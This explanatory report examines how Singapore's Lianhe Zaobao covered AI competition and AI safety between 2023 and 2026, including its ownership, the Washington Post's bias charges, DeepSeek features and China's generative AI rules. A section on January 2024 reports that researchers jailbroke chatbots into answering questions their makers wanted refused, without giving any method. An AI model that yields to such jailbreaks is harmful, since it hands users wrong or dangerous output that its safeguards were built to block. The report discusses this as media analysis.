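# How Lianhe Zaobao covered AI rivalry and AI safety, 2023 to 2025

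## What is Lianhe Zaobao, and how independent of Beijing is it?

Lianhe Zaobao (联合早报, "United Morning Post"), usually shortened to Zaobao, is the largest Chinese-language daily newspaper in Singapore. It serves the country's ethnic Chinese majority. It has a China section and correspondents in Beijing, Shanghai, Taipei, Hong Kong and other Asian cities. It also has millions of online readers in mainland China, where the authorities allow few foreign newspapers.

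From 2023 to 2025, the United States tightened limits on selling advanced chips to China, American and Chinese AI models competed, governments held three summits on AI safety, and China issued its first rules for public generative AI services, which produce text or images on request. Zaobao's reporters and contributors wrote about this rivalry in Chinese from outside the mainland, for an audience that Chinese censors can partly cut off. The value of their work as evidence of Chinese-language opinion abroad depends on how freely they wrote, which the paper and The Washington Post publicly disputed in July 2023.

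### Ownership and public money

The paper dates from 16 March 1983, when the Singapore editions of two older Chinese dailies, Nanyang Siang Pau and Sin Chew Jit Poh, merged. Their publishers expected readership to shrink because Singapore's schools were teaching English as the first language. In 1984 the merged company joined the publisher of The Straits Times, the main English daily, in a new group, Singapore Press Holdings (SPH). Iswaran (2021), then communications minister, described the 1984 merger in *Ministerial Statement by Minister S Iswaran at the Parliament Sitting* as a way to preserve the vernacular press, and quoted the founding prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, on the problem of "how to preserve at least one quality Chinese newspaper".

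In 2021 the newspapers passed to SPH Media, a new not-for-profit company that depends heavily on the state. The government committed up to S$900 million from 2022 to 2027, according to *SPH now meets readers wherever they are* (Chin, 2026), an article in the group's own Straits Times. *SPH Media Trust to receive S$260 million funding for FY2024* (Martens, 2024) reported that the company received S$320 million over the first two financial years and missed some of its targets. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), told parliament that it had provided S$260.6 million for the 2024 financial year and had budgeted another S$28.9 million to reward good performance. Officials judge that performance on trust, satisfaction, reach and engagement, according to the company's executive chairman, Chan Yeng Kit. Chan succeeded a former cabinet minister in October 2026.

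The government also appoints SPH Media's directors, according to *Singapore media regime whack-a-mole with Chinese misinformation (Part I)*, a report by the US government-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia. Jaw-Nian Huang, a Taiwanese scholar of Chinese influence, told the broadcaster that the Singaporean government fundamentally controls the country's media, and that China's economic and cultural pull also has some effect on the Mandarin outlets. If he is right, Zaobao is close to the Singaporean government, but it is unclear how much China shapes what it prints.

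### Readers at home and on the mainland

Lianhe Zaobao's circulation in Singapore has fallen. Hammond's *The Favourable Partner* cites the publisher's annual report for a 2014 figure of 187,900 copies a day, including 39,300 digital copies. The Washington Post gave the same total for 2015 and 144,000 for 2020; the figure for 2021 was 136,900. These numbers may be unreliable, because SPH Media later confirmed finding inconsistencies in its circulation data, according to Marketing-Interactive's *3 reasons govt will continue to fund SPH Media despite circulation debacle*. The Post reported that the company no longer publishes circulation figures.

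Zaobao's website opened in August 1995. One version is for readers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and another, relaunched in September 2016, is for Singapore and the rest of the world. Zaobao reports about 4 million monthly readers in China. Radio Free Asia repeated an estimate of five million a day from a 2019 report by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. A daily audience cannot be larger than a monthly one, so the two figures probably measure different things, and the monthly one is safer to use.

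The Chinese authorities can cut off this readership at will. In 2009 they temporarily blocked the site, and analysts in China linked the block to a Zaobao article headlined "Cyber Crackdown in China Angers Netizens". Users reported another block in 2017. In 2019, during the Hong Kong protests, the paper lost its main page on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app. The blocks suggest that the paper has printed things the censors disliked, but they also give its managers a commercial reason not to do so again. The China version of the site may also differ from the others. When Radio Free Asia's reporters searched it for "reeducation camps", they got no results. The other versions returned articles, though none about human rights in Xinjiang, the western region where China has interned Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

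### What counts as the paper's own view

Zaobao's news reports, editorials and signed commentaries do not carry the same authority. Staff and correspondents write the news reports, drawing on international agencies, Western and Chinese media, and official statements. Editorials (社论) are unsigned. Outside contributors, including academics from China, Japan and the United States and some Chinese officials, write the signed commentaries in the opinion section. When the Washington Post asked about these contributors, the paper answered that its official position appears only in the editorials. *Washington Post article made biased comments & unfair statements* (Li, 2023), published on the Singapore news site Mothership, includes that answer in full. A signed column attacking American chip policy is therefore evidence of its author's opinion and of what the editors were willing to publish, but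 does not establish an editorial line.

ThinkChina, an English-language online magazine that Zaobao launched in 2019, carries its own commentary on China and translations of articles from the paper, including opinion columns. The magazine's editors choose what to translate, so the selection may not be representative of the paper. A separate English edition of Zaobao opened only on 5 November 2026. AI models translate the articles and copy editors review some of the translations, as Chin reported in *SPH Media launches multilingual editions of key news titles* (2026).

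### The charges of July 2023

On 24 July 2023 the Post published "In Singapore, loud echoes of Beijing's positions generate anxiety", by Shibani Mahtani, a Singaporean journalist, and Amrita Chandradas. They alleged that Zaobao routinely repeated some of Beijing's worst falsehoods, such as denials of abuses in Xinjiang and the idea that "foreign forces" had instigated protests in Hong Kong and on the mainland. According to Mothership's summary, they based this on an analysis of more than 700 Zaobao articles from 2022 and early 2023 and on interviews with ten anonymous current and former Zaobao reporters.

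The Post did the analysis with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by the Australian government. Rice Media's *Behind the Headlines* pointed out in an interview with Mahtani that the institute also receives money from the US State Department. Mahtani said the partners used a scraper, a program that collects web pages automatically, to search Zaobao's articles for references to pro-China sources. In its questions to Zaobao, the Post described the sample as all the paper's 2022 articles on selected topics, including Taiwan, Xinjiang, and protests in China and Hong Kong. It reported that Zaobao cited and published state or pro-Communist Party sources more than any other kind in these articles. Zaobao most often reprinted two Taiwanese newspapers, China Times and United Daily News, which the Post classed as pro-party.

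The Post also looked closely at Zaobao's coverage of the "blank paper" protests of late 2022, when demonstrators against China's Covid lockdowns held up empty sheets. Zaobao's first articles all referred to Chinese state sources, and repeated the state's account of the Urumqi fire that set off the protests. At least nine stories mentioned accusations of foreign interference without a contrasting view.

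The count of sources is weak evidence on its own. Any newspaper reporting on China quotes Chinese officials a good deal, and the totals depend on how one classifies the two Taiwanese dailies. The nine one-sided stories are stronger evidence, because the complaint about them concerns what the reporters left out.

The charge about columnists was more specific, and Zaobao did not deny it. Since 2016 the paper had run regular columns by at least two Communist Party officials while describing them only as commentators on China affairs. Deng Qingbo directs the online propaganda and comment division of the Cyberspace Administration office in Hunan province. Ding Songquan sits on the party committee of Huzhou College in Zhejiang province. A third columnist, Xing Yuchao in Hong Kong, reportedly sometimes wrote identical columns for Zaobao and the party-owned China Daily.

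The Post based its account of the motive on the ten reporters, who said Lianhe Zaobao's leaders feared losing the Chinese market and its advertising, and put access ahead of critical coverage.

### The replies from Goh and Lui

*Singapore's top Chinese newspaper strongly refutes 'biased comments and unfair statements'*, in The Star, reported that Zaobao's editor, Goh Sin Teck, responded a day later. Zaobao accused the Post of selectively leaving out facts and not adequately reflecting the answers Zaobao had sent before publication. Those answers addressed the charges one by one.

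Zaobao denied that the risk of being blocked in China decides what it reports. It said it keeps its usual stance even though mainland users sometimes cannot open a particular report, or any report. It also said that it quotes international agencies and Western media heavily too, that it does not choose sources by political leaning, and that for any country "official local data and information is the primary source". The Post had also reported that China's ambassador, Sun Haiyan, urged an editor at SPH Media to help tell positive stories about China. Zaobao answered that it deals with many ambassadors, and that it had printed a piece by Sun in November 2022 as a right of reply to a column by its editor-in-chief.

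Lianhe Zaobao defended its handling of the columnists by saying that it did not want to reject views because of a writer's background, that readers in the region gain from understanding how Beijing thinks, and that observers of China know people there with private titles often hold official posts. The paper checks contributors' backgrounds as far as possible but respects how they wish to describe themselves. It also publishes Chinese critics of the government under pseudonyms.

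This is the weakest of the answers, because a pen name protects a dissident, while a vague job title for a propaganda official hides the fact readers most need to judge the column. Chong (2023) added in *Amid Contending Narratives, A Read on U.S. and PRC Messaging in Singapore* that Zaobao and The Straits Times usually require contributors to identify themselves, which makes the exception harder to explain. Mahtani told Rice Media that pro-China views have a place in Singapore's press and that the complaint was about disclosure. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong came close to granting the point that September. At a dinner for the paper's centenary, counted from the founding of its older predecessor in 1923, he praised its independence and then urged it to make sure readers know whom foreign contributors speak for.

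The government's formal rebuttal had come earlier, from Singapore's ambassador in Washington. Lui (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, made these points:

- Singapore's mainstream media, Zaobao included, reflect the country's own social concerns and history.
- As a former ambassador to China, Lui had often heard Zaobao's readers of various nationalities call its coverage balanced.
- Singapore does not take sides, and 86% of Singaporeans in a July 2022 government poll wanted it that way, with 4% for leaning towards China and 4% towards the United States.
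- Singaporeans get their international news mainly from American and British media.
- It is "misguided" to expect Zaobao to resemble the Post.

Much of this concerns foreign policy and public opinion. Lui did not discuss the sampled articles or the two officials' columns. The Post printed an edited version on 7 August that left out the word "wrongly", which Lui had used to describe the Post's portrayal of Zaobao. The embassy publicly objected to the cut.

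### Hammond's corpus study

Daniel Hammond, a lecturer in Chinese politics at the University of Edinburgh, had earlier used word counts to study how Zaobao portrayed China. He used the paper's own search engine to collect online stories from September 2008 to October 2015, and compared 98 articles containing the phrase "China and Southeast Asia" with 185 containing "China and Singapore". With the text-analysis program AntConc, he identified words that were unusually frequent compared with a standard collection of Mandarin newspaper prose. He then chose two terms, "South China Sea" and "development", and read 20 random extracts for each term from each set of articles.

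"South China Sea" occurs 166 times in the regional stories and 28 times in the stories about Singapore, which makes it about ten times as frequent in the regional stories after adjusting for the different lengths of the two sets. "Development" is about 1.7 times as frequent in the Singapore stories. The word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security" and so recurs in Chinese writing on AI, reached the top fifty only in the regional set. Hammond concluded that the paper acted as China's "critical friend", writing warmly about ties between China and Singapore and criticizing China through its coverage of the region's troubles.

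The tone of a story also depended on who was speaking in it. Passages favourable to China's position in the South China Sea tended to be those reporting Foreign Minister Wang Yi. Hammond's extracts mixed news, editorials and opinion pieces, so it is unclear whose criticism they contain. The stories also end in 2015, well before the period covered here. If the pattern lasted, doubts about Chinese AI policy probably reached Zaobao's readers mostly through quotes from outsiders and reports of regional worries.

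### What the readers think

At the end of 2023 the polling firm Ipsos surveyed Singaporeans of Chinese descent for Radio Free Asia's fact-checking unit and found that 22% used Zaobao as a primary news source. When asked how they would describe the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, 56.2% of Zaobao readers were unsure or unable to comment, the highest share in any group. Another 32.1% called it political oppression, compared with 42% of people who got their news from Western outlets such as CNN and the BBC.

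Radio Free Asia reported a sampling error of 3.1% but no sample size. That error normally implies about 1,000 respondents, of whom about 220 would be Zaobao readers, and the margin for a group that small is nearer 7 points. The ten-point gap is therefore only just larger than chance might produce. The gap may also have little to do with the newspaper, since people who prefer a Chinese-language daily may differ from CNN viewers in age or family ties to China. Still, the many "unsure" answers fit a newspaper that prints little about Xinjiang better than one that persuades readers of Beijing's case.

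### Where AI comes into the dispute

One of the Post's six questions concerned Zaobao's partnership with SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that the US government has sanctioned over alleged complicity in abuses against Uyghurs. Zaobao described the partnership as a one-year, non-binding arrangement to explore how AI could improve its visual content and user experience, and as one of many such projects with technology partners. The arrangement gave the paper a business link to the Chinese AI industry, though nothing in the exchange suggests that it affected reporting.

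The Post's findings apply only loosely to AI coverage. The sample ended in early 2023, a few months into the chatbot boom, and covered some of the subjects on which Beijing tolerates the least dissent. An editor who fears being blocked in China presumably has less reason to hold back on chips or chatbots than on Xinjiang. The columnists are a more direct concern, because Deng Qingbo's office belongs to the regulator that writes China's rules for generative AI.

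The anonymous reporters said Zaobao reported neutrally on issues core to Singapore and ran Beijing's narrative on the rest. US export controls look like a core issue because, as Chong noted, Singapore gets no compensation when its companies must comply with American restrictions on technology sales to China. China's domestic AI rules look much less like one. If the reporters are right, Zaobao's stories about chips should be balanced, and its stories about the rules should lean on Chinese officials. But Zaobao says it treats official local information as its primary source, which would produce much the same reliance on officials without any bias. A reader can distinguish bias from this sourcing practice by checking whether a report on the rules also quotes anyone who objects to them.

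## How did it report the US–China contest and new AI models?

In late 2024 and early 2025, several of Lianhe Zaobao's articles on AI gave the US–China contest less space than a reader might expect. The writers and the people they quoted mostly asked what AI would do for workers, small firms and small countries. By mid-2026 the paper was repeatedly tagging stories about Chinese models "US–China tech war" (中美科技战), and chip supply had become a main subject.

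The earlier pieces are few and come from the opinion and feature pages and an interview, not from daily political news, so they cannot confirm the anonymous reporters' claim that Zaobao is neutral on matters core to Singapore. They do show that the editors chose mainly academics at Singapore's universities to explain AI to readers.

### ChatGPT, and a commentary reprinted on the mainland

On 16 September 2024 Lianhe Zaobao (2024) printed the commentary 为什么每个人都需学习AI技能 ("Why everyone needs to learn AI skills") by Ho Teck Hua (何德华), president of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) and founding executive chairman of AI Singapore, the national AI programme.

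Ho wrote that people had long thought of AI as a specialized tool, such as the software that helps radiologists read X-rays. Then the American company OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in late 2022, which showed that AI could become a general-purpose technology like the computer or the smartphone. Ho expected AI skills to be a condition of getting a job within ten years, and cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI would affect nearly 40% of jobs worldwide. Most people would need to know where a chatbot is likely to go wrong, rather than how to program, because developers train these systems on incomplete and sometimes false data. Ho's argument is about employment and does not depend on which country the chatbot's maker comes from.

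A week later the commentary also reached mainland readers through an abridged version in Reference News (参考消息), a newspaper published by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The Chinese web portal Sohu carried that version on 23 September as *新媒：为何每个人都需学习 AI技能？* (2024), or "Singapore media: why does everyone need to learn AI skills?"

Reference News kept Ho's first sentence and then skipped to the paragraph on jobs, cutting the passage that contains the X-ray example and the whole account of ChatGPT as the turning point. It also replaced a subheading about recognizing AI's limits with a neutral one, "Pay attention to two groups". Other changes bring Ho's phrasing closer to mainland usage, and one spells out ChatGPT's name in Chinese as "chat generative pre-trained transformer".

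The main cut removes the credit Ho gave to an American product, but the rest of the text does not support a political reading very well. Reference News labelled its version an excerpt, and editors short of space usually cut background first. The excerpt keeps ChatGPT as Ho's example of a useful tool, although OpenAI does not offer it in mainland China. It also keeps the warnings about unreliable output, despite the new subheading.

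The first two characters of the mainland headline, "Singapore media" (新媒), matter more because they attribute the argument to Singapore's press, while Zaobao had printed it as one man's opinion. Reference News named Ho and listed his job titles in its introduction, but someone who saw only the headline would mistake a university president's view for the newspaper's.

### A commentary on world order, 28 January 2025

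DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese start-up, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in several steps before answering, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Eight days later, Zaobao's opinion section published *Artificial intelligence rebuilds the international order*, a commentary by two outside contributors (Bai and Liu, 2025). Bai Shipan is a visiting professor at NTU and the National University of Singapore (NUS) and a director of the Singapore Blockchain Association. Liu Hongjie is a research consultant at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI and runs an education company. Their commentary is available on a blog in machine translation, so its argument is clearer than its exact wording.

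Despite the title, Bai and Liu named neither the United States nor China. They did not mention DeepSeek either, perhaps because they had finished writing before it became news. Their subject is power in general. AI, they argued, will change the world as much as another round of globalization would, for these reasons:

- Large technology companies already create knowledge faster than other research institutions, and they have enough capital to buy promising start-ups before these can list on a stock exchange.
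- Whoever leads in a new technology tends to write its rules, and through them decides how countries and industries divide the work.
- A country's strength will depend less on population, land and the size of its economy, and more on how much computing it can put to use.

The third point is encouraging for a small, rich country such as Singapore, though Bai and Liu did not say so. The first is less encouraging, because the companies they described are not Singaporean.

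They then argued that international competition has crowded out discussion of whether humans can still control AI. They wrote that "some recent academic studies" show machines will surpass human intelligence unless someone restricts AI's development, and they reported warnings that AI weapons could be as dangerous as nuclear ones. They therefore concluded that no single country can balance security and development, and called for more global dialogue.

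This is the most alarmed in tone of the Zaobao texts from these months, and also the vaguest. Bai and Liu did not identify the studies, and they proposed no treaty, institution or negotiation. They named no countries, so they did not have to say who should slow down first, which is the hardest question in any agreement between rivals. The omission also made the piece easy to print in a newspaper with readers on both sides of the contest.

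### The interview with Ho Teck Hua

Ho appeared in the paper again soon afterwards, this time in an interview with Han Yong May, Zaobao's executive editor. NTU Singapore (2025) announced the interview on 1 February 2025, twelve days after R1 came out. According to the university, Ho discussed how AI can improve lives, AI in Singapore (including the country's open-source language model, SEA-LION), and what US–China competition means for Singapore. The university described Singapore's possible role as a "trusted neutral AI hub".

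Lui, the ambassador, had defended neutrality as foreign policy, but for a hub it is a commercial advantage that Singapore can offer companies and researchers. Neutrality is also difficult to maintain, because it depends on decisions in Washington. In mid-January the outgoing Biden administration had issued a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries, including Singapore, could buy. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

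Ho had a stake in how Singapore was seen. He chaired AI Singapore, the programme that develops SEA-LION, and his university would gain from any hub. The interview is good evidence of how Singapore's AI establishment wanted to present the country, but weaker evidence that American and Chinese companies saw it that way.

### DeepSeek as a household tool, 21 February 2025

Zaobao's fullest treatment of DeepSeek from this period was a long feature in its lifestyle section by Huang Shaowei (黄少伟), a senior reporter on the paper's supplement desk (Huang, 2025). Its headline was 从中国走向全球：DeepSeek潜入寻常百姓家 AI人人可亲, roughly "From China to the world: DeepSeek slips into ordinary homes, and AI becomes approachable for all". The same blog carries a machine translation of the feature.

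The geopolitics comes early and does not last long. Huang noted that DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, and that it had upset the global AI race and made countries reassess China. After that the feature is mostly an explanation of how the model works and who can use it. Huang quoted three experts:

- Li Boyang, an associate professor of computer science at NTU
- Anthony Tung (邓锦浩), a professor of computer science at NUS
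- Vladislav Tushkanov, who manages an AI research team at the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky

Huang quoted no Chinese or American officials and nobody from DeepSeek. The Post's complaint about reliance on Chinese state sources does not apply to this article.

Li explained the engineering and reported DeepSeek's claim that it had trained its model for about $6 million on 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, while estimates for OpenAI's older GPT-4 ran from $80 million to $100 million. Li attributed the low figure to DeepSeek, but the comparison still makes the company's costs look too low. The figure covered only the final training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and left out the earlier research and experiments.

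Huang attributed the savings to American export controls, which had forced DeepSeek to get more out of the chips it had. One method was to bypass CUDA, the standard software for programming Nvidia's chips, and write some instructions in a lower-level language. Li compared CUDA to an air conditioner remote that changes the temperature only by whole degrees. To change it by half a degree, an engineer has to open the machine and adjust the parts. The comparison is good, but it could mislead readers about the politics, because the lower-level language is also Nvidia's. DeepSeek had made better use of American hardware but still depended on it.

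Tung explained the other method, called a mixture of experts, with a Chinese proverb in which three cobblers together are wiser than Zhuge Liang, a famous third-century strategist. The cobblers stand for the small specialized networks within DeepSeek's model. The model has 256 of these but uses only eight for each question, which takes much less computation than using all of them.

Tung also made the argument that gives the feature its headline. He had worried that small and medium-sized companies could not afford AI. DeepSeek let anyone download and adapt its model for free, and engineers can use a process called distillation to transfer much of its ability to smaller models that run on a laptop or phone. The same reasoning applied to Singapore, which has fewer resources than the American technology companies and could now do more with them. "Previously, we had no choice, but now we do,"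 he told Huang. In this account, having a second supplier matters more than who wins the contest.

#### Doubts about DeepSeek

Huang also included doubts. Li pointed out that DeepSeek still failed at multiplying longer numbers, and said OpenAI's reasoning models had the same kind of weakness. That assessment soon became outdated, but it kept the feature from being entirely positive.

On privacy, Huang mentioned that DeepSeek's app had just been withdrawn in South Korea. Tushkanov answered that someone who runs the model on their own computer sends no data to anyone, while the chatbot is a cloud service with the same risks as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. He added that researchers had found a security hole in a DeepSeek database, which the company quickly fixed.

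The distinction is correct, but it is in tension with the promise of AI for everyone. The full R1 is far too large for a home computer, and the distilled versions that fit on one are less capable. An ordinary person who wants the full model therefore has to use a cloud service and accept the privacy risk Tushkanov described.

Huang's handling of censorship is most relevant to the dispute over the paper's leaning. Huang told readers that DeepSeek refuses questions about the "June Fourth" incident (the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown), Taiwan's sovereignty, Tibet and Xinjiang, or answers them in line with the Chinese government. An editor determined to avoid offending Beijing could have dropped that paragraph. But the only comment on it came from Tushkanov, who said every company must obey the laws of its own country and that this was not a technical or safety issue. Huang quoted nobody who disagreed,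 so the passage gives the facts but fails the test of whether a report includes an objector. Huang could have put to Tushkanov the obvious objection that a model people use for schoolwork or to search for information can pass the government's account on to users who never asked about politics.

#### American and Chinese users of the same model

The last third of the feature is about business, where the divide between the two countries was less clear. The American companies Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon had made R1 available to their customers. In China, Tencent was testing it inside WeChat, Baidu was adding it to its search engine, and more than 200 companies had announced that they would use it.

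Huang also suggested that pressure from DeepSeek might have led OpenAI to release its o3-mini model quickly and give free users access. It is doubtful that DeepSeek sped up the release, because OpenAI had announced in December that it planned to release o3-mini around the end of January. Giving free users access is a more plausible response to a free competitor.

### How this compares with coverage elsewhere

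In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review, an American magazine about the press, observed that much of the media had seen DeepSeek through "a geopolitical lens". It illustrated the mood with a post by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called DeepSeek's R1 model "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The magazine's observation was an editor's impression and was not based on a count of articles.

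The magazine interviewed Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World. Zhou objected to the stereotype that every Chinese company and engineer is trying to beat America. She had read posts on X by DeepSeek's researchers, who were discussing technical problems with colleagues at American companies and seemed proud of a scientific result. She said Chinese entrepreneurs mostly want to get out of the tech war, which brings them trouble in both countries.

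Neither Huang's feature nor Bai and Liu's commentary resembles the Sputnik story. Huang's feature, which is close to Zhou's approach in some respects, treated R1 as engineering that American companies were also glad to use, and nobody quoted in it described R1 as a threat. Bai and Liu kept to geopolitics, but they saw the danger as coming from competition itself rather than from one of the competitors.

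Huang did, though, repeat a storyline that Zhou had criticized, in which American chip controls led China to invent a model that needs fewer chips. Zhou accepted that R1 weakened the case that better AI always needs more chips. But she also noted that DeepSeek had stockpiled Nvidia chips early and built on research that Silicon Valley had done with large numbers of them. Huang left out both facts, which makes the controls look more like a blunder than they probably were.

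Zaobao's feature also lacks the voices of Chinese founders, which Zhou thought were missing from foreign coverage. She explained that founders avoid attention, especially from foreign media, because they cannot control how a journalist will frame what they say. Writing in Chinese does not seem to have helped Huang reach them, since the feature relies on local professors and company announcements.

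Some of the contrast with American coverage comes from genre. In any newspaper, a lifestyle feature about a new product will contain less geopolitics than a front-page story, so it would be fairer to compare Huang's article with American technology columns. Genre is a weaker explanation for the choice of experts. A professor in Singapore has much more reason to ask what the model costs to run than whether America is losing.

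### The pieces of 2026

Two articles from June 2026 return to the themes of early 2025. On 4 June Lianhe Zaobao published the reporter Liu Sha's *学者：全球AI不会变成中美两个阵营* (2026), "Scholars: global AI will not turn into two camps, Chinese and American". Liu kept the earlier view from outside the contest, accepting that the two countries dominate AI but denying that everyone else must join one of them. The next day Zhang Fan's signed commentary, *中国人工智能的隐形天花板* (2026), "The invisible ceiling of Chinese AI", discussed chips in connection with the limits of Chinese AI, whereas Huang's feature had described a chip shortage that made Chinese engineers inventive. Zhang's commentary opens with Trump's arrival in Beijing on 13 May with 17 business leaders, at least four of them from the semiconductor industry, including the heads of Nvidia and Qualcomm. Zhang took this as better evidence than any communiqué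 that chips were what really worried both governments.

Later reports moved between these two views. On 26 June, Lianhe Zaobao's *智谱AI模型低成本高性能 或能再创DeepSeek时刻* (2026) reported industry analysts' view that a cheap and powerful model from the Chinese company Zhipu could bring another "DeepSeek moment". In October, *美国AI企业对中国同业领先优势大幅收窄 降至新低* (2026) cited a Bloomberg research report that the American lead had shrunk to a record low and that this threatened American technological supremacy. Bloomberg's judgment is much closer to the Sputnik story than anything in Huang's feature. On 17 November, the column *下午察：中国AI大模型经历“至暗时刻”？* (2026) asked whether Chinese models were going through their "darkest hour", because DeepSeek was rationing access for lack of computing power. On 3 December, *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had published data on how Huawei's new chips performed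 under heavy use, which could make Chinese companies less dependent on Nvidia.

That last headline mixes Singaporean and mainland usage, a small sign of where the paper's language comes from. The editors used 晶片 for "chip", the usual word in Singapore, rather than the mainland 芯片. But they called Chinese computing power 国产, "domestically produced", as a mainland writer would, though the Huawei chip is as foreign to a reader in Singapore as the Nvidia one. The expression is common in the Chinese technology industry, and the editors may have used it out of habit.

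## How did it report AI risk, the safety summits and China's rules?

Zaobao also uses the same word for AI safety as mainland newspapers, *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". Safety is freedom from accidents and unintended harm, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, while security is protection against somebody hostile, such as a hacker, a spy or, for the Chinese government, a separatist. A headline about "AI安全" can therefore introduce a story about machines escaping human control, stolen data or censorship, and readers have to read the article to find out which.

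Five Zaobao pieces show how the paper has handled these dangers. One, a local story from January 2024, is about misuse. The other four, reports and commentaries from September and October 2026, are mostly about AI that nobody controls. None is about the safety summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, the US–China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Singapore Consensus (a 2025 agreement among researchers on priorities for AI safety research) or China's rules for generative AI. Zaobao may well have reported all of these, but the Post's and Hammond's samples both end too early to show how.

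### *Anquan* in China's own rules

Chinese officials use the word in several senses within a single document. Seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures in July 2023, and Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe them as China's first binding regulation on generative AI. *Anquan* appears in these places, among others:

- Article 1 gives national *anquan* as one purpose of the rules.
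- Article 3 commits the state to giving development and *anquan* equal weight (发展和安全并重).
- Article 6 encourages companies to use chips, software and data that are *anquan* and trustworthy.
- Article 13 obliges them to provide a service that is *anquan*, stable and continuous.
- Article 17 requires an *anquan* assessment of any service that could sway public opinion or mobilize people.

An English translator would write "security" in Article 1 and "safe" in Article 13, and could reasonably use either word in Article 3. None of the 24 articles concerns AI escaping human control.

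The final rules are looser than the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published in April. That draft required companies to submit a security assessment before launching any product to the public, according to Reuters' *China publishes interim rules on generative AI*. The July text limits the requirement to the services described in Article 17, and exempts companies and universities that develop AI without offering it to the public. The regulator also removed the draft's fines and the power to terminate a service, according to PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Offenders can still face penalties under older laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and officials can suspend a service if its owner refuses to correct it. The regulator kept the requirement that AI output uphold "core socialist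 values", the Communist Party's official list of civic virtues.

These rules contain provisions that a newspaper could use to present them as censorship, consumer protection, industrial policy or safety. Hong Kong Free Press' *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023) treated the April draft mainly as a control on speech. Reuters emphasized the government's wish to support the industry while the economy was recovering slowly from the pandemic. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, combined the two, writing that Beijing wanted both the benefits of ChatGPT-like services and political security. The rules could also be covered as consumer protection, because they require companies to keep children from becoming addicted to chatbots, avoid collecting unnecessary personal data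 and answer complaints.

Regulators have since made the political meaning of *anquan* more precise. *How China Sees AI Safety*, Colville's analysis for the China Media Project, describes standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it every month, and guard against 31 "main safety and security risks", with violations of core socialist values listed first. One of the main bodies behind the standards also helped write sample questions in which advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power.

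Colville was disputing the view that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had based that view partly on a pledge by 17 Chinese companies in December 2024. The companies called their commitments *anquan* in Chinese and "AI safety and security" in English. Colville pointed out that ten of the 17 had contributed to the standards, and concluded that the pledge probably put political security first too. That inference is reasonable, but a company can help the government write censorship tests and still worry about losing control of its models.

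For a February 2025 feature on DeepSeek, Vladislav Tushkanov, the Kaspersky manager, told Huang that the model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen or Taiwan freely was not a safety issue. Under the official Chinese definition, how a model handles such topics is a safety issue, and a model that answered openly could fail the regulator's *anquan* test. The feature did not mention this definition.

### Misuse at home, January 2024

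On 4 January 2024 Lianhe Zaobao printed local reactions to the news that researchers at Nanyang Technological University had "jailbroken" chatbots, getting them to answer questions their makers wanted them to refuse. The headline, 暴露AI风险 加剧人们对科技矛盾心理, means roughly "AI risks exposed, deepening people's mixed feelings about technology". The reporter interviewed four people, three of whom spoke mainly as users of AI or as people whose work it was changing.

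The head of the translation company Elite Asia welcomed the time AI saves on legal documents of more than 100 pages. She feared that a jailbroken chatbot could produce wrong or harmful information and cost businesses money. She also warned that companies using free services may leak their own data and so make jailbreaking easier, and she recommended private servers and human checks. The article conflates data leaks with jailbreaking here. A company that pastes a contract into a free chatbot risks exposing confidential information whether or not anyone jailbreaks the chatbot.

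A translator and proofreader worried that people would use AI to make fakes, and even to help make weapons. She said exhibitors at a recent media congress in the United Arab Emirates had shown that one photograph and a voice recording were enough to make a person appear to read fake news in several languages. A schoolteacher with a computing degree thought the university's work had demonstrated AI's extraordinary ability to evolve by itself, but the danger he saw was that people could manipulate AI into breaking its ethical rules.

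The article's only AI specialist, the director of industry innovation at AI Singapore, found the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists reasonable. Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google in May 2023 and began warning the public about the technology. The director said that in the wrong hands AI would spread fake news, launch cyberattacks and mass-produce extremist speech.

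The article presents Hinton as a critic of irresponsible users. He did warn about malicious users, but the article leaves out his more famous warning that AI might become more intelligent than people and take control from them. Nobody in it mentions extinction, loss of control, the United States or China.

The director thought that with AI, as with other powerful technologies, everything depends on using it properly. The director offered AI Singapore's apprenticeship programme as a remedy, saying it makes trainees aware of the ethical and *anquan* issues in AI. The word *anquan* appears only here in the article, and it clearly means safety. The director was also promoting the programme, and the reporter ended the article with that answer, without asking anyone whether better-trained engineers would stop a determined fraudster.

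### Beijing answers the call to slow down

By September 2026 Lianhe Zaobao was covering AI risk as a matter of diplomacy. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published a long essay urging the industry to develop its models more slowly. Three days later Zaobao published *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* (2026), whose headline means "China answers the AI 'slowdown' argument by advocating multilateralism; scholars say US–China cooperation on AI must be separated from strategic competition". The reporter, Liu Liu, began with China's foreign ministry, which said that no single country or company could produce an effective solution.

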